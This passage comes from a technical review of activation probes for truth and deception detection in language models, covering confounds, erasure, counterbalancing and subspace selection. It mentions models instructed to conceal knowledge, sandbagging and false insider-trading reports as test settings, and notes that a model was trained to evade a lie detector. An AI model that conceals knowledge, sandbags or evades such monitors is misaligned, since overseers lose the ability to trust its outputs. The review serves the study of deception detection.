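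The standard probe's training statements contain no instructions, so the probe can't have learned this from a cue in the text. The researchers suspect that training models to be honest links dishonesty with disobedience in their activations. The effect varies between models. Trained on the same data, a probe for Gemma 3 27B scored 0.906 for persona belief and 0.050 for compliance, while one for Gemma 4 31B scored 0.001 and 0.514.

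To fix the problem, the researchers changed the training data. They added yes-or-no questions with a system prompt that told the model to give the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" when the correct answer was Yes. The correct answer therefore always goes against the system prompt and is improbable. Each question appeared once with each answer, labeled by whether that answer was correct. They also put all the statements in chat format and took the activation at the token that ends the model's turn, which is the same in every text.

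The table's last column comes from an additional test with 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, that reject basic facts. The same persona prompt comes before both correct and incorrect answers, so the prompt can't indicate which answers are correct.

| Probe for Llama-3.3-70B | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance | Fact-denying personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard truth probe | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 | 0.607 |
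| Activation from the end-of-turn token | 0.923 | 0.465 | 0.164 | 0.898 |
| Chat format as well | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| Wrong-answer instructions as well | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.975 |

Changing the token produced most of the gain on personas, but only the new questions fixed compliance. The final version of the probe, which adds a third topic, did about as well. It averaged at least 0.900 across the personas on each of the three models, but scored only 0.693 on the persona of a Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3.

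The perfect scores on the three tests are less impressive because the new training data set truth against likelihood and compliance, just as the tests do. The personas are better evidence. Passing the three tests also doesn't prove that a probe is free of shortcuts. On Gemma 4, an older probe that uses the model's reply to "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but 0.171 on the personas. That probe uses the activation at the reply's Yes or No, so the answer token might contribute to the gap, but the cause wasn't isolated.

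### Correct answers that the model rejects

A model's own opinion of its answer also usually agrees with whether the answer is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated this opinion from actual correctness in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Lu sampled eight answers to each question, kept one correct and one incorrect answer, and asked the model whether each was correct. The questions were about mathematics or film actors, so the answers were numbers and names, not Yes or No. Lu recorded the activation at the end of the answer, before asking for the judgement.

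The informative cases are correct answers that the model confidently rejected and incorrect answers that it confidently endorsed. A probe for correctness should score the correct answers higher. Lu built difference-in-means probes from correctness labels on one subject and tested them on the other. The endorsed incorrect answers scored higher in all eight combinations of model and transfer direction, with AUROCs between 0.567 and 0.874.

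A simple version of Lu's model explains how this can happen even though the probe never receives the model's judgements. Suppose the activation stores correctness with strength $a$ and self-judgement with strength $b$, along perpendicular directions. Let $g$ be the share of correct answers that the model endorses minus the share of incorrect answers that it endorses. The difference in means then includes both directions, and endorsed wrong answers outscore rejected correct ones by an average of

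$$4\,(g\,b^2 - a^2).$$

If $g$ is 0.5, the probe sides with the model's judgement as soon as that signal is about 1.4 times as strong as correctness.

Lu also estimated a separate direction for each signal. The self-judgement direction transferred in all eight cases, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928, while the correctness direction scored below 0.5 in every case. Adjusting for answer length and probability didn't remove the difference. But Lu selected questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and kept only confident judgements, so the results don't show how often a probe would make this mistake in ordinary use.

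How bad this is depends on what the probe is for. A probe meant to catch factual errors needs to give low scores to wrong answers that the model endorses. For detecting lies, a probe that follows the model's judgement may be preferable, since a model that endorses a wrong answer isn't lying about it. Even then, the probe may be tracking commitment to an answer, as it seemed to when Tran asked models to repeat themselves.

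### Training on honest answers and testing on concealed ones

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, looked for answers that a model knows but hides. On a task with two options, a probe trained and tested on concealing responses scored 0.985. A probe can score this high without any signal for truth. If the model always lies, the probe only has to detect which option the model picked and choose the other.

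As a control, Dingeto trained the probe on honest responses and tested it on concealing ones, where the relation between output and truth is reversed. Its score fell to chance. A probe that detected only the output should have scored close to 0, so the activations probably differed in other ways too.

A second readout survived this control. It uses questions with more than two options and takes an activation at the last token of each option, before the model answers. From questions that the model answers correctly when it is honest, Dingeto computed the average of

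$$h_{\text{correct}} - \text{mean of } h_{\text{wrong}},$$

and then picked the option whose activation scored highest along that direction. Anything that is the same for every option cancels, including an instruction to lie. Knowing which wrong option the model will choose also no longer identifies the right one.

In eight models told to hide their knowledge, this method found the right option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models couldn't answer, it found the right option 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. These results are hard to compare directly with the first probe's because both the task and the readout changed. The method also needs a list of candidate answers, and Dingeto trained a model to evade it without erasing the model's knowledge.

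### Keeping the components that transfer

Erasure removes a named signal and keeps everything else. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, instead select the parts of the activation that a probe may use. They computed the top 100 principal components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations in honest and deceptive role-play scenarios. They then trained probes on subsets of these components and tested the probes on other kinds of deception.

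They first chose the components using labelled examples from the new setting, to see how much selection could achieve. Between 8 and 15 components were enough to come close to a probe trained directly on that setting. Most of these were not the components that an ordinary probe weighted most heavily.

Next, Yoo and Skapars selected components without using any data from the new setting. A language model read the examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described what distinguished them, and rated how well the distinction would carry over to other settings. They kept the 19 components with the top rating.

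| Test setting | All activations | 19 selected components | Chosen with labels from the test setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report about insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Unlike erasure, selecting components doesn't require anyone to label a nuisance signal or remove every trace of it. But it discards far more of the activation, since the probe keeps only 19 dimensions, whereas LEACE removes just one for a two-valued label. Selection also doesn't guarantee that the probe avoids shortcuts, because a selected component can still contain one. Yoo and Skapars tested one model and one training set, and selection had little room to help on a third test setting, where the ordinary probe already scored 0.874.

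### Erasure or counterbalanced data

The main alternative to erasure is counterbalanced data, such as the balanced contrast pairs, where the shortcut doesn't predict the label.

| Approach | Needed beforehand | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | A label for the nuisance signal in each text | Nonlinear traces, and loss of truth when the two labels are correlated |
| Task-conditional LEACE | Both labels, with examples of every combination | Nonlinear traces |
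| Counterbalanced data | Texts where the signal disagrees with truth | A truth feature that is mixed with the signal |
| Component selection | Examples from which to interpret each component | Shortcuts that look general |

None of the first three approaches helps with a signal that nobody has thought of. For known signals, counterbalancing often needs no more information than erasure. He and colleagues point out that fitting any eraser requires labels for the signal it is meant to remove, and the signal also has to vary in the data. The standard truth probe's training statements contain no instructions, so LEACE could not estimate a compliance direction from them. A researcher would have to write texts that obey and disobey instructions, and could then train the probe on those texts directly.

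The answer token is usually even easier to counterbalance. The exception is when the data consist of a model's own answers and the model is nearly always right, which is also when ordinary LEACE does the most damage. Jayabahu recommends answer symbols that don't reveal the answer, like the random letters in the game with allies and rivals.

Counterbalancing stops a shortcut from predicting truth in the training data, but the probe's score can still depend on it. In the two-number example, a probe that has only $x_1 = s + d$ will still use it after balanced training, because it has no other information about truth, and its score will still change with the token. LEACE would make the average score equal for both tokens, but only by deleting $x_1$. Comparing the scores of true texts that end in Yes with those of true texts that end in No would reveal the balanced probe's dependence on the token.

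Balancing several signals at once may not require covering every combination, of which there are 32 for truth and four two-valued signals. The wrong-answer instructions make both likelihood and compliance conflict with truth by adding just one kind of question, and Alavi's rule suggests that truth only has to outweigh the remaining shortcuts.

A greater risk is mislabelled data. Researchers increasingly use language models to generate such examples, and an edit meant to change only the style of a false statement may accidentally make it true while the label stays the same. In Alavi's model, if the truth feature matches the label with probability $p$ and one remaining shortcut does so with probability $\rho$, the classifier gets every kind of text right as long as the share of such errors stays below

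$$\frac{p-\rho}{2p-1}.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the limit is about 17% for one shortcut and 1% for two. If the data are otherwise noise-free, a single error can be enough. In one of Alavi's simulations, one bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero once the classifier had fitted it, though penalizing large weights made the classifier somewhat more tolerant of such errors.
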